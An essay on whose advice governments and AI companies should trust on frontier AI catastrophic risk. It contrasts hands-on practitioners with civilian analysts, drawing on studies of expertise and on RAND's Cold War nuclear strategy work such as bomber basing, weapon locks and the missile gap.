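# Civilian and practitioner expertise in advising on frontier AI risk

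## Who are the civilians and the practitioners, and what can each know?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies and governments take advice on catastrophic risk, which here means the risk of harm on the scale of mass death, economic collapse or lasting loss of human control, though statutes set their own definitions. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) lists three ways such harm could happen: people could misuse a model, for instance to develop a new biological weapon; they could lose control of a powerful system that pursues goals; or the technology could upset the balance of power between states badly enough to set off a military escalation. No AI system has yet caused harm on that scale, so no adviser can draw on experience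 of it.

Advisers are either practitioners or civilian analysts. Practitioners build, test, operate or secure the system in question. In frontier AI, they include engineers who train models, testers who attack models to find out what they will do, and security specialists who keep thieves from copying a model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up the trained model. Civilian analysts advise without having done any of this work. Most think-tank fellows, lawyers, economists and officials who work on AI are civilian analysts, and some of them are very well informed.

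The term "civilian" comes from nuclear history, where a civilian strategist, such as an analyst at the RAND think tank, was someone outside both the armed forces and the laboratories that made the bombs. The scientists in those laboratories were also legally civilians, but they had designed the weapon and knew it at first hand, so it makes more sense to class them with the practitioners. In AI, nearly everyone involved is legally a civilian. The useful distinction is between people who have worked on the models and people who have not, so a retired general who advises on AI without having worked on the models counts as a civilian.

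### Hands-on knowledge and independence

Practitioners differ from civilians in having worked on frontier models. People often confuse this distinction with the one between insiders and outsiders, which is about whether an adviser depends on the company that makes the models. There are insiders and outsiders among both practitioners and civilians.

| | Depends on the developer | Independent of the developer |
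|---|---|---|
| **Hands-on knowledge** | Laboratory engineer, who trains, tests or secures the company's models | Independent evaluator, who tests the models or reviews the company's safety claims from outside |
| **No hands-on knowledge** | Company policy officer, who speaks for the company to governments | Think-tank analyst, who studies the models' effects and the rules for them |

The evaluator is an outsider and a practitioner. The policy officer is an insider who may work near the engineers without ever having run a test. The claim that "insiders know best" is therefore ambiguous, since it could refer to the engineer or the policy officer, and only the engineer has worked directly with the AI systems.

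Both axes are matters of degree. Even a highly skilled evaluator depends on the access a developer grants, which by default is limited. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the public and policymakers know little about how companies develop, safeguard, evaluate and deploy most advanced models, and least of all about models used only inside the companies. Some of that secrecy protects legitimate trade secrets. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) adds that most legal duties begin when a company releases a system externally, so internal use doesn't alert regulators. The paper also notes that the internal version can have a different configuration and more privileged access than the one customers get. An outside tester who has examined only the public version may therefore not know how the internal one behaves.

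People also move between these categories over time. An engineer who leaves for a think tank immediately gains independence but also starts to lose hands-on knowledge.

### The decisions that need advice

Brookings' *The implications of artificial intelligence for national security strategy* draws a warning from nuclear history, in which a small group of experts, the so-called priesthood, helped spread the belief that policymakers had to become deep experts before they could contribute anything useful. AI could easily develop a similar priesthood. But the warning doesn't establish how much expertise a particular decision requires, which varies from one decision to the next.

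The advice needed also differs by who is deciding. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) describes frontier AI as having no single centre of control, because no organisation holds the whole chain, which runs across borders from the model through computing power and applications to deployment. Company boards, ministers, legislators and regulators each ask for advice on their own part of it. Five decisions come up often.

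- Whether to release a model. Someone has to know what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold against a determined user, which is testers' knowledge. Someone also has to know who would want to misuse it and what those people still lack, and then judge how much risk the public should bear for the benefit. Engineers have no special standing on that last point.
- Whether to pause training. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a project to define in advance the risk thresholds that would halt it, with a wide buffer between a capability that staff must report and one that stops the work, and wants both technical staff and leadership to be able to call an emergency halt. To apply such a rule, someone must be able to tell a new capability from a bug in the test. Someone else must have a view on what rivals will do in the meantime.
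- How to secure the weights. The company's security engineers know the network. Intelligence services know the attackers. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND finding that keeping weights from a motivated state may be impossible without government help, so neither body of knowledge is enough alone.
- Where to set legal thresholds. A US executive order of 2023 required developers to notify the government of models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, until its reversal in January 2025. Picking the number takes technical knowledge. Seeing what a rule leaves out takes a lawyer's eye: Hastings-Woodhouse observes that even while the order stood, it never obliged companies to run specific evaluations or to report particular capabilities.
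- How to respond to an incident. The technical teams who work directly with the models will learn of trouble first. Getting the news to someone with the power to act is a problem of government machinery, and an old one. The United States set up a system for urgent intelligence in 1959, and within a year it had cut the time for a critical message to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

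For a hypothetical single AI project under US government control, Hastings-Woodhouse would give a board of technical experts binding authority over training and system permissions, and would put foreign adversaries and diplomacy in a separate division. The board would then depend on people who can explain what that division's findings mean for a decision about training. The ability to carry knowledge between groups in this way is itself a kind of expertise.

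### Doing the work and talking about it

In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, the sociologists Collins and Evans (2002) asked whose advice a society should value on technical matters, given that political decisions are made faster than scientists reach agreement. They started with sociologists like themselves. A sociologist who studies physicists begins knowing nothing about physics, and after some years may reach "interactional expertise", which is enough to hold an interesting conversation with the physicists and to analyse what they do. "Contributory expertise" is enough to contribute to the physics. Physics World's *Spot the physicist* describes people with interactional expertise as fluent in the language of a specialism but not in its practice.

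Contributory expertise does not require a degree. After the Chernobyl disaster, radioactive fallout contaminated the hill pastures of Cumbria in north-west England, and government scientists advised the local sheep farmers. The farmers knew how their sheep grazed and how rainwater moved on the fells, and they had kept sheep near the Windscale-Sellafield nuclear plant for decades. Collins and Evans, drawing on a study by Brian Wynne, judge that the farmers' expertise exceeded the scientists' in some respects. The scientists were reluctant to listen. Collins and Evans argue that only one side needs to understand the other's language for their knowledge to be combined, and that side is then responsible for combining it. If it will not, the other side needs a representative who can.

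Not every analyst needs to become an engineer, or every engineer a student of government, as long as someone involved understands both fields. A government that receives engineers' reports but employs nobody who can question them has failed to combine the two kinds of expertise.

Collins and Evans are more critical of a third group, scientists who speak outside their own specialism. They think such scientists have no more authority than any other citizen and give a reason to be wary of them. Researchers at the centre of a dispute hear the counter-arguments daily and stay unsure for a long time, while those just outside it learn of the dispute from summaries and become certain sooner. This could equally describe a confident dismissal of AI risk by someone who has read the headlines or a confident prediction of doom.

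Commentators objected that nobody can tell who the real experts were until a dispute is over. Collins and Evans reply that governments have to choose their experts before then. They are right, and this explains why a theory of expertise would be useful, but it doesn't guarantee that governments using it would choose the right people.

Collins tried to find out by experiment whether interactional expertise is real or just familiarity with jargon. He used an imitation game, in which a judge puts written questions to a genuine member of a group and to someone pretending to be one. According to *Expertise revisited I* (2016), he and Evans first used it to look for interactional expertise among colour-blind people and people with perfect pitch. Collins then took the test himself. He had followed the physicists who search for gravitational waves (faint ripples in space-time) since 1972, and for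 a decade from the mid-1990s he spent more time with them than with his fellow sociologists, but he could not do their calculations or help build their detectors.

*An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) reports a test in which Collins and a gravitational-wave physicist each answered seven technical questions set by another physicist in the field. Nine more gravitational-wave physicists then read the paired answers with the names removed, knowing that one of the two respondents was Collins. Seven could not tell which one he was, and the other two picked Collins as the physicist.

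In 2015 Collins, worried that he had lost touch, ran a bigger version of the test, with eight new questions and a maximum of 32 marks. Four gravitational-wave physicists marked the answers. They gave physicists from their own field 27 on average, Collins 25, and astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department 19, scarcely more than the 17 they gave two social scientists who knew his work. Two social scientists with no background in the subject marked the same answers and could not tell who knew the field. They gave those four groups 19, 20, 17 and 19, respectively.

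That last result may matter most to anyone who hires advisers, because a minister choosing between two people who speak fluently about AI is in roughly the same position as those markers. The astronomers' score is also a warning, because a professor of computer science who has never worked with a frontier model may be in about the same position as the astronomers.

The evidence is limited because the only subject was the experimenter himself, and he had put in decades of effort. Specialists could also recognise the right answers to the questions he was asked, which is not true of most questions about catastrophe. Physics World also questions what it means to learn the language of a way of life without fully taking part in it, and the scores cannot settle that.

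Collins's account of how his expertise declined is at least as instructive as his success. He was sure that the physicists were wrong about why one would build a detector underground. His answer had been correct ten years earlier, but physicists had since changed their minds. He found it hardest to recover his sense of whom to take seriously. In 1996 Joseph Weber, a pioneer whose colleagues no longer believed his claims, published a respectable-looking paper. Collins asked around and found that he was the only person who had read it. He says that the paper looked to an outsider like possible Nobel prize work, and twenty years later the automatic filter of the main physics preprint server still let it through.

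Collins kept his expertise current by talking with people over coffee and dinner at conferences he was free to attend. An analyst of frontier AI has fewer such chances, because much of the relevant talk happens inside companies that have reasons to keep it private. The field also changes faster than detector design did, so an analyst's fluency probably becomes outdated in well under the ten years it took for Collins's.

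### What practitioners know and cannot easily say

Tacit knowledge is skill that people acquire by doing and cannot fully write down. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, a 2009 paper by the psychologists Kahneman and Klein, describes a standard example, a study of nurses in neonatal intensive care who could spot a life-threatening infection in an infant before the blood tests came back positive. The nurses could not at first explain how they did it, but interviewers drew out the cues by taking them through particular cases. Some of these cues had not yet appeared in the medical or nursing literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Researchers later used the findings to build a training programme for new nurses.

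Tacit knowledge sometimes goes unstated only because nobody has asked about it properly. The people who questioned the nurses were not nurses, so a civilian analyst can do the same, provided the practitioners have the time and permission to talk.

Operational knowledge, which people gain by running a system, overlaps with tacit knowledge. It includes how the system fails, which workarounds keep it going, and what the records leave out. Much of it could be written down.

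Other tacit knowledge belongs to a group more than to any member of it. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) reports an argument by Collins and Thorne that scientists' sense of which papers deserve attention forms in conversations within small, closed circles of experts. Weber's unread paper is an example. Staff at a frontier laboratory presumably share similar knowledge, such as which evaluations (structured tests of what a model can or tends to do) everyone there quietly discounts, and which colleagues' alarm carries more weight. An interviewer would need a long stay to learn this, and a government that reads only the published results will miss it.

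### When experience deserves trust

None of this shows that experienced people judge well. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how expert intuition goes wrong, and Klein had spent his documenting its successes, but they found that they mostly agreed, which neither had expected. They concluded that an expert's intuition deserves trust when the environment is regular enough to offer valid cues and the expert has had long practice in it with quick, unambiguous feedback. A fire commander who senses that a building is about to collapse meets both conditions, while someone who forecasts politics decades ahead meets neither. Kahneman and Klein cite Philip Tetlock's long study, in which highly educated specialists made long-term political forecasts no better than untrained newspaper readers did.

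An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the expert is right, because correct and mistaken hunches feel the same to the person having them. Fractionated expertise, as Kahneman and Klein call it, makes the problem worse. The same professional is skilled at some tasks and unskilled at others, and often neither the professional nor the client can tell where the skill ends. Auditors, for example, may be good at assessing accounts receivable but much worse at spotting signs of fraud.

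Frontier engineers look like a clear case of fractionation. A tester finds out at once whether an attack got past a safeguard, and an engineer who changes a training run sees the effect within hours or days. Their hunches about such things have been corrected thousands of times and deserve a hearing even when they cannot explain them. Still, Hastings-Woodhouse notes that new capabilities can surprise the developers themselves, and a feel for the last model may mislead them about the next. The same engineers have had no valid cues or feedback for estimating the chance that AI kills a million people by 2040, yet they can bring to that estimate the same confidence they earned on the other tasks.

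Civilian analysts meet the two conditions for fewer of their judgments. A lawyer who has watched companies respond to one rule after another has had some feedback, though it arrives slowly and its meaning is often disputable. Analysts are in the same position as engineers when judging the chance of catastrophe. Kahneman and Klein cite a review by James Shanteau that found poor performance among experienced intelligence analysts, court judges and stockbrokers. Long-range advice on AI is much more like those jobs than like firefighting.

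One response would be to use a formula for such judgements. Kahneman and Klein describe a comparison across 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, in which simple statistical rules were more accurate than human judgement in 63, about as accurate in 65 and less accurate in 8. Rules do better where cues are weak because they apply the cues the same way every time. But building a rule requires a set of similar past cases and a measurable outcome, and AI catastrophes offer neither. A threshold that a company or a legislature fixes in advance keeps some of the benefit, because nobody can adjust it at the last minute to suit a launch date, but people still have to judge where to set it.

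### Questions that science can ask and cannot answer

Some of the difficulty lies in the questions, which are of a kind that the nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg called trans-scientific in *Science and Trans-Science* (1972). These are questions of fact that can be stated in the language of science but that science cannot answer.

His first example was low-level radiation. Experiments at high doses showed that 30 roentgens of X-rays double the mutation rate in mice. If the effect is proportional to the dose, 150 millirems, close to the yearly exposure that authorities then accepted, would raise the rate by half of one per cent. Checking this directly at the usual 95 per cent confidence level would take about 8 billion mice. At 60 per cent confidence, it would take 195 million.

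The other example is closer to AI. To estimate the odds of a catastrophic reactor accident, engineers drew a tree of component failures and combined the known failure rates. They got about one in ten million per reactor per year. Nobody could prove that the tree included every way a reactor could fail. Nobody could test the estimate either, since at that rate you would have to run, say, 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years to expect a single accident.

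Weinberg pointed out that the same problem can contain both a scientific question and a trans-scientific one. Experts agreed that if every safety rod in a certain type of reactor failed just as the turbine tripped, the result would be a catastrophe unless there were further countermeasures. But well-qualified experts disagreed about whether all the rods could fail together, and no experiment would settle the question. AI risk also raises both kinds of question. Testers can measure whether a model with its safeguards switched off will find a working attack on a given piece of software. Whether the safeguards, monitoring and security around the model could all fail in the same week is a trans-scientific question, like the one about the rods.

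*Science and Trans-Science*, a letter to the journal that published Weinberg's essay of the same name, called for a further distinction between questions that science can never answer and those it cannot answer yet. The distinction is useful for AI because the science of evaluating models is young. Better methods will probably turn some of today's matters of opinion into measurements, but they will help less in estimating the probability of a failure that nobody has thought of.

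By this test, neither kind of adviser can give a scientific answer on the overall chance of catastrophe. In Weinberg's account, the practitioner has one duty that the civilian cannot take over, which is to say where the science stops. He thought this was hard for people with a position to defend. In the dispute over low-level radiation, for example, neither side would admit that science could not resolve the question. He also thought that competence is what matters in an adviser on a scientific question, but that credibility matters at least as much on a trans-scientific one. In terms of the four-cell table, a laboratory engineer is the best witness to what a model did in testing, but independence matters more when the question is whether the testing was enough.

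Weinberg, a practitioner himself, gave the public some credit for the safety of American reactors. For years, Soviet engineers built pressurised-water reactors without containment shells, arguing that the primary systems were so rugged that the accident a shell guards against was not credible. In the United States, where the public could join the debate, designers added one safety system after another. Weinberg considered this emphasis an advantage, and he credited public participation to the extent that it had caused it. He noted that newer Soviet designs had containment shells, but that an outsider could hardly judge how far the American debate had influenced the change.

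### Why quiet years do not settle who was right

When catastrophes are rare, it takes a long time to learn from events which adviser is right, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a calm adviser puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 per cent a year and an alarmed adviser puts it at 10 per cent. A government gives each an even chance of being right. Five years then pass without a catastrophe.

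If the calm adviser is right, five quiet years had a probability of 0.99^5, about 0.95. If the alarmed adviser is right, it was 0.90^5, about 0.59. What the evidence is worth depends on the ratio:

(0.99 / 0.90)^5 ≈ 1.6

The quiet years favour the calm adviser by about 1.6 to 1, which raises the government's belief that this adviser is right from 50 per cent to 1.6 / 2.6, or about 62 per cent. Although the two estimates differed by a factor of ten and the calm adviser now looks vindicated, the government has learned little about which of them is right. It would need 31 quiet years to reach 95 per cent. If the advisers had said 0.1 per cent and 1 per cent, five quiet years would move it only to 51 per cent, and reaching 95 per cent would take over three centuries.

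A catastrophe would be much stronger evidence, multiplying the odds by ten in the alarmed adviser's favour, but by then the advisers' track records would hardly matter. The calculation also overstates the evidence because it treats the yearly risk as constant. If both advisers expect the danger to grow as models improve, the early years provide even less evidence about who is right. And a warning that people act on may prevent the event that would have confirmed it, so the alarmed adviser's record can look worse because the warning was useful.

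Smaller claims can be checked sooner, such as when a model will pass a given test or whether a safeguard will survive a month of attacks. Advisers can build a track record on these claims, and both insiders and outsiders have begun to do so. Even the best of them may have what Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise, meaning skill at some tasks in a field but not others. A good record of predicting test scores doesn't show that someone can estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

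## How good was civilian advice on nuclear strategy?

Much of what American officers had learned in the Second World War lost its value after atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. The officers knew how to run fleets of bombers, but no one had fought an enemy who could retaliate with atomic bombs. Alain Enthoven, an economist who went from RAND to the Pentagon, supposedly told a general that he had fought just as many nuclear wars as the general had.

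Military officers and civilian academics started on an equal footing when they considered what the atomic bomb was for. According to Vick and Ashby's 2021 history for RAND, General Hap Arnold, who commanded the Army Air Forces, had three senior airmen study the question in the autumn of 1945. They reported within a month that a surprise attack could now decide a war before the country had time to mobilise, so the United States needed a bomber force on constant alert. The following year Bernard Brodie, a political scientist at Yale, wrote that the chief purpose of armed forces had been to win wars and must now be to avert them. The two conclusions were compatible, and neither was based on experience of nuclear war.

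Officers still knew more than civilians about how bombers flew, broke down and refuelled, and a civilian who got those things wrong would get the strategy wrong too. RAND gave civilians a way to learn about bomber operations. It began in March 1946, when the Army Air Forces contracted with the Douglas Aircraft Company to house an independent group of civilians, which Arnold funded with about $10 million in unspent wartime research money. The group became a separate non-profit corporation in 1948. According to an anniversary history by RAND (1996), its founders wanted ready access to the Air Force at every level and as much freedom as possible to choose research goals. Staff visited factories, depots and flightlines. The Air Force gave them access to its operations, technology, intelligence and plans, according to RAND, and later sent young officers to Santa Monica to work in the research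 teams. By 1950 RAND also had one of the largest scientific computing installations in the world.

Few outside advisers have ever had access like that. It came from a single client, the Air Force, so RAND's analysts were only partly independent of the officers they advised.

### The bomber-basing study

In the summer of 1951 the Air Staff, the planners at Air Force headquarters, asked RAND some questions about bomber bases. Albert Wohlstetter, who had trained as a mathematical logician, led the work. RAND had already tried to design the best bomber force in a 1950 study that the Air Force rejected. Wohlstetter's team took the bombers as given and asked where to base them.

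In the full report, *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (April 1954), Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues started from four distances: from the base to its targets, to the best entry points into Soviet defences, to its source of supplies in the United States, and to the places from which the enemy could attack it. A base close to its targets saves fuel and time but is also close to the enemy's bombers. Considering each distance separately would miss this trade-off, so they costed whole systems, including the bombers each would lose on the ground. This was systems analysis, RAND's method of comparing entire weapon systems by cost and effect under stated assumptions.

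Strategic Air Command (SAC) ran the bombers that would carry out a nuclear attack. The Air Force had planned for it to have about 1,600 B-47 medium bombers (including reconnaissance versions), some 300 older B-36s and a wing of new B-52s in 1956. A B-47 could strike targets 1,750 nautical miles away and return without refuelling, but bases in the United States were between 3,300 and more than 6,000 miles from Soviet industry. The Air Force therefore planned to keep most of the bombers on 30 American bases in peacetime and fly the medium bombers to about 70 overseas bases once war began. The team compared four ways of covering the distance.

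| System | How the bombers would fight | What the team found |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced overseas bases | From bases near the Soviet Union | Short flights, but heavy losses on the ground if the enemy has many bombs |
| Intermediate overseas bases | From bases further back | The worst of the four: long flights, and nearly as vulnerable |
| US bases with air refuelling | From home, with tanker aircraft | Safer bases, but so many tankers that little money remains for bombers |
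| US bases with ground refuelling | From home, with a short stop overseas for fuel | The most targets destroyed for the money |

Tanker costs rise faster than distance, because each extra tanker adds less range than the one before. The team estimated that a B-47 system would cost three times as much at a radius of 3,600 miles as at its unrefuelled radius, five times as much at 4,200 miles and ten times as much at 5,200 miles. A refuelling base on the ground added only about 15 per cent to the three-year cost of a bomber wing. In a summer campaign to destroy 80 per cent of a set of Soviet industrial targets, the air-refuelled force cost 3.2 times as much as the ground-refuelled one.

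The team then assumed that the enemy attacked first. A single high-altitude attack with 120 atomic bombs on the American bases, as the Air Force planned to defend them in 1956, might destroy 75 to 85 per cent of the medium bombers. With enough warning to fly the aircraft away, the loss fell below 20 per cent, but many of the bases were too near the edge of the radar network to get that warning. The overseas bases were more vulnerable. Five-sixths of them were within 100 miles of the sea, warning times were very short, and a handful of bombs could destroy most of the bombers that had survived the attack at home. A bomber that stopped only to refuel would spend two or three hours on a base near enemy territory, and the enemy would have to guess which base and when.

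The best feature of the study, I think most readers would now agree, is how the team handled its ignorance of the enemy.

They ran each system against a light attack (30 bombs of 100 kilotons, 200 bombers) and a heavy one (120 bombs, 400 bombers). Advanced overseas bases cost less than air refuelling under the light attack but lost that advantage under the heavy one. The cost of the ground-refuelled system barely changed between the two. A general who distrusted the intelligence estimates could still use that result, since it didn't depend on which estimate was right.

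Wohlstetter and colleagues recommended ground refuelling, supplemented by tankers, and a long list of smaller measures. They wanted radar warnings to trigger the evacuation of SAC bases automatically, at a threshold low enough that crews would get practice two or three times a year. They also wanted bases to stock the parts that a blast would break, such as control surfaces and bomb-bay doors. Those parts rarely wear out, so bases held few of them, and an otherwise repairable bomber might sit idle for weeks. The researchers needed access to depots and flightlines to learn this, because they could not have worked it out from first principles.

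The team listed several limits to the study. Most of the campaigns it analysed had only one kind of target, Soviet industry. Against an army on the move, overseas bases did better, because bombers there could respond faster. Wohlstetter and Rowen (1952) admitted in *Campaign Time Pattern, Sortie Rate, and Base Location* that most of RAND's formal analyses had left out the timing of a campaign, to which the Air Force gave great weight. By 1954 the team had found that even if overseas bombers flew twice as often, the ground-refuelled force destroyed targets faster for the same budget, because it had more bombers left to fly.

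### How much of it the Air Force adopted

RAND's historians credit the study with convincing Air Force leaders that the vulnerability of the bombers was urgent, but the service rejected its main recommendation, which was to refuel bombers at forward bases. It chose air refuelling instead, which the team had judged too expensive. General Curtis LeMay, who ran SAC, wanted more B-52s and freedom from foreign bases. Air Force leaders also expected, correctly, that the government would pay for tankers, given the priority it attached to nuclear forces. Funding was the deciding issue, and the generals judged it better than the economists did. Soviet hydrogen bombs then made the forward bases look much less safe.

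RAND was not alone in giving this warning. Wohlstetter and colleagues acknowledged that the Air Force's plans were already moving towards their preferred system while they worked, and they thanked officers on the Air Staff and at SAC for help. Air Force operations analysts examined the warning problem in 1954, and RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956) lists their report among several studies finding that a feasible attack on SAC would be devastating. RAND probably sped up a change that some officers already wanted, but it is hard to say by how much.

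Some of the advice also became obsolete quickly. In the same year as the full report, Wohlstetter and Hoffman (1954) concluded in *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* that every defence planned or recommended for the 1950s, including their own, would be useless against intercontinental missiles arriving with almost no warning. They started again, and the 1956 report called for some fifty measures, at about 5 per cent of planned spending on SAC and its defence. It argued that a surprise attack could still prevent a sizeable American reply. It also criticised the Air Force's war games, too many of which fixed the amount of warning in advance and sent the attackers straight into the defences to give the defenders practice. Officers who played these games got plenty of feedback, but only on how they performed against an enemy that made their job easier.

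From 1958 the Air Force kept part of its bomber force on ground alert, and it spread its bombers over more bases. By that measure SAC took the problem seriously, regardless of who deserves credit for the changes.

The study showed that the Soviet Union could destroy the bombers under certain assumptions, but it could not show that Soviet leaders would try, so the danger may have been smaller than RAND believed. To argue that they might try, RAND cited Pearl Harbor. On 26 November 1941 an American staff conference thought a Japanese attack improbable because the risks to Japan were too great. Japanese planners were meanwhile debating whether their odds at Pearl Harbor were 60 to 40 or 40 to 60, and they went ahead anyway. That is a fair reason not to rely on an enemy's caution, but it is only one case, and a Soviet leader in 1956 would have been staking his whole country on every part of a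 very complicated attack going to plan.

The study nonetheless became a model. *Analysis for Military Decisions* (Quade, 1964), a collection of lectures from a RAND course for decision-makers, included a case history of the basing study. The lectures covered the uses, weaknesses and possible abuses of analysis. Readers also took Wohlstetter's conclusions further than he did. When a General Smith thought he was belittling overseas bases, Wohlstetter replied in RAND's *On the Value of Overseas Bases* that he considered them indispensable and had written about only one of their functions.

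### Accidents and coded locks

A force on constant alert keeps more weapons ready to use, under more people's control. Fred Iklé, a sociologist at RAND, worked with a psychiatrist, Gerald Aronson, and a statistician, Albert Madansky, to study what could go wrong. In October 1958, *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation* (Iklé, 1958) proposed locks on the weapons and more sensors to keep a warhead from firing outside its intended use.

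The Air Force could point out that no weapon had ever gone off by accident. That is weaker evidence than it sounds. Suppose crews have handled weapons 10,000 times without a detonation. If the true chance per handling were 3 in 10,000, a clean record would still turn up about one time in twenty:

(1 − 0.0003)^10,000 ≈ 0.05

So the record cannot confidently rule out a risk of about 3 detonations for every 10,000 times a weapon is handled. At that rate, a busier force that handled weapons 100,000 times should expect about 30 detonations.

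Practitioners had studied the risk of accidental detonation before RAND did. The Army studied what level of risk was acceptable in 1955, and Sandia, the laboratory that engineers the non-nuclear parts of American weapons, built on that work in a 1957 report that the Federation of American Scientists has discussed. The Army study compared nuclear accidents with disasters the country had suffered in the previous half century. But Sandia's engineers noted that their probability figures generally covered only bombs and warheads, not the safety of the whole weapon in service. Figures for component failure left out the risk from a tired or disturbed man with access to a bomb. Iklé's group was well placed to fill that gap, because a psychiatrist and a sociologist would think to consider human behavior.

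The locks themselves came from engineers. Late in 1960 Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, toured NATO bases with members of Congress. He later recalled that at one allied base, a young American soldier with a rifle was the only guard for fighter-bombers loaded with American atomic bombs. Agnew went to Sandia, where Donald Cotter and other engineers had a coded switch that could block a weapon's firing circuit. They showed it to the congressmen. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered such locks, now called permissive action links, for American weapons in Europe.

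Iklé had written down the idea more than three and a half years before that order, so he has a claim to priority, but his paper didn't get the government to act. Agnew, Sandia and the congressional committee had more influence, because Agnew had seen the lone guard himself, Sandia had a working device, and the committee could put pressure on the government. SAC resisted locks for years because it feared they would stop a weapon from working when it was needed. RAND probably deserves credit for helping to define the human side of the risk, and weapons scientists and politicians for getting the locks fitted.

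### Schelling on surprise and communication

Thomas Schelling, an economist who spent time at RAND and then taught at Harvard, asked how two countries might stumble into a war that neither wanted. His 1958 paper, *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, focused on the advantage of striking first. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country would lose 100 if the enemy struck first, 50 if it struck first itself, and nothing if both held back. Let p be the chance that the enemy is about to strike. The country's expected loss is 100 × p if it waits and 50 if it strikes, so striking looks better once p passes one half. The enemy reasons the same way and knows that the first country does too, so a false alarm on one side can raise the fear on both.

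If both sides instead protect their forces, so that even a country that strikes first will lose 95, striking looks better only if p exceeds 95 per cent, and a government can wait out an alarm. Each country should therefore want the other's retaliatory forces to be safe as well as its own. Schelling and Morton Halperin developed this idea in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), which defined arms control as any military cooperation between potential enemies that made war less likely, less destructive or less costly to prepare for. On that definition, a treaty could do a great deal of good without changing the number of weapons.

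False alarms were a practical worry. Schelling's *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960) considered how an accident or a troublemaker might set off a war, and *Air Force Magazine* ran the article with an introduction that called for forces able to survive an attack and respond with care. Goldstein and Miller, two critics on the left who were unimpressed by the whole field, wrote in *Accidental War* that "There are no experts on Accidental War", only people who read newspapers and RAND reports with more or less imagination. They had a point, since nobody had observed such a war, but officers did have experience of false alarms. Goldstein and Miller themselves cited a 1962 press report in which the SAC commander explained that he had not alerted the president during one alarm because he suspected a fault in the warning system.

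Schelling's advice helped bring about the "hotline" between Washington and Moscow. In 1961 he chaired a government committee on war by accident, miscalculation and surprise, which favoured a direct link between the two capitals. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive, and the two governments agreed to set up the hotline the following June. Others, including Gerard Smith at the State Department and Jess Gorkin, a magazine editor, had also pressed for it. The crisis did more to get the hotline built than any of these people did, but it helped that officials had already thought the proposal through.

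Schelling's theory of how wars start is more open to dispute. He and others often pointed to 1914, when mobilisation timetables supposedly dragged governments into war. The historian Marc Trachtenberg re-examined the evidence in *History and Strategy* (1991) and concluded that the statesmen had understood what mobilisation meant and had not lost control in that way. If he is right, the best-known example of the danger is a poor one, and the danger may have been smaller than the theory suggested. The case for protected forces and quick communication still holds, because their expense is small compared with the harm of the war they might prevent.

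### The Gaither report and the missile gap

The worst civilian forecast of the period was about Soviet missiles. In 1957 President Eisenhower asked a panel to study shelters for the population. Its first chairman was Rowan Gaither, a lawyer who also chaired RAND's board, and its members soon widened the study to all of nuclear defence. Wohlstetter briefed them. In November, a month after Sputnik, the panel warned that the Soviet Union might have a significant force of intercontinental missiles by 1959 and that SAC would then be critically vulnerable. It proposed spending more than $40 billion over five years, about half of it on fallout shelters.

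Fred Kaplan's *The Wizards of Armageddon* (1983) describes a visit to SAC by Robert Sprague, an industrialist who had taken over the panel with William Foster. Sprague learned that the bombers could not have taken off in the warning time available. LeMay told him that American reconnaissance flights would reveal Soviet preparations and that he would destroy the Soviet force before it took off. Sprague objected that this was not national policy, and LeMay replied that it was his own. RAND had rejected such a plan in 1956 because it believed an American government would need too much time and consultation to decide on a first strike. The civilians had described the official policy correctly but had not accounted for what LeMay intended to do.

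Eisenhower accepted some steps to protect the bombers but rejected most of the spending the panel proposed. He had seen U-2 spy plane photographs that most of the panel had not seen, and they showed little sign of a Soviet rush to build missiles.

The alarm spread anyway, and the columnist Joseph Alsop predicted that by 1963 the Soviet Union would have 1,500 intercontinental missiles to America's 130. According to RAND's historians, the Soviet Union actually had 100 and the United States had 631. Alsop's predicted ratio of Soviet to American missiles was too high by a factor of about 70.

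Government estimates varied almost as much. In June 1961 the intelligence agencies gave these figures for Soviet missile launchers ready at about that time:

| Estimate | Launchers |
|---|---|
| Air Force intelligence, June 1961 | About 120 |
| CIA, June 1961 | 50 to 100 |
| Army and Navy intelligence, June 1961 | No more than a few |
| Joint estimate after new satellite photographs, September 1961 | 10 to 25 |
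| Later count for 1961 | 4 |

Neither civilians nor soldiers were consistently better at estimating the size of the Soviet missile force. The Air Force's estimates were the least accurate, although it ran America's own long-range missiles and so knew most about operating them. The Army and Navy came closest. They had argued that nobody had found firm evidence of a large deployment, but a big Soviet force would also have strengthened the Air Force's case for a larger share of the budget, so it is hard to tell whether good judgement or rivalry led them to the better estimate. The CIA's civilians fell in between, and the Gaither panel had been wrong about how fast the threat would grow.

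RAND's record on the missile gap is mixed. Its engineers had designed a reconnaissance satellite by 1951, and their later recommendations fed into Corona, the satellite programme that settled the question. RAND's historians also cite a finding that Kennedy administration officials with RAND connections were especially sceptical of the gap. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked at RAND then, remembered it differently. In *The Doomsday Machine* (2017), he wrote that colleagues did not believe him when he told them in the autumn of 1961 that the gap was about ten to one in America's favour. Both accounts can be true, since the people who had moved to Washington saw the new intelligence first. In either case, satellite photographs corrected the error, and better reasoning from the old evidence probably would not have done so.

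### Being right and being heeded

In *Blind Oracles* (2006), the historian Bruce Kuklick gave the harshest verdict on the civilians' influence. He argued that the strategists' ideas seldom caused what governments did, and that politicians mostly used them as respectable reasons for choices they had made on other grounds. Parts of the record fit his argument. The Air Force was changing its basing plans before the RAND report appeared, and it chose the kind of refuelling its commander wanted.

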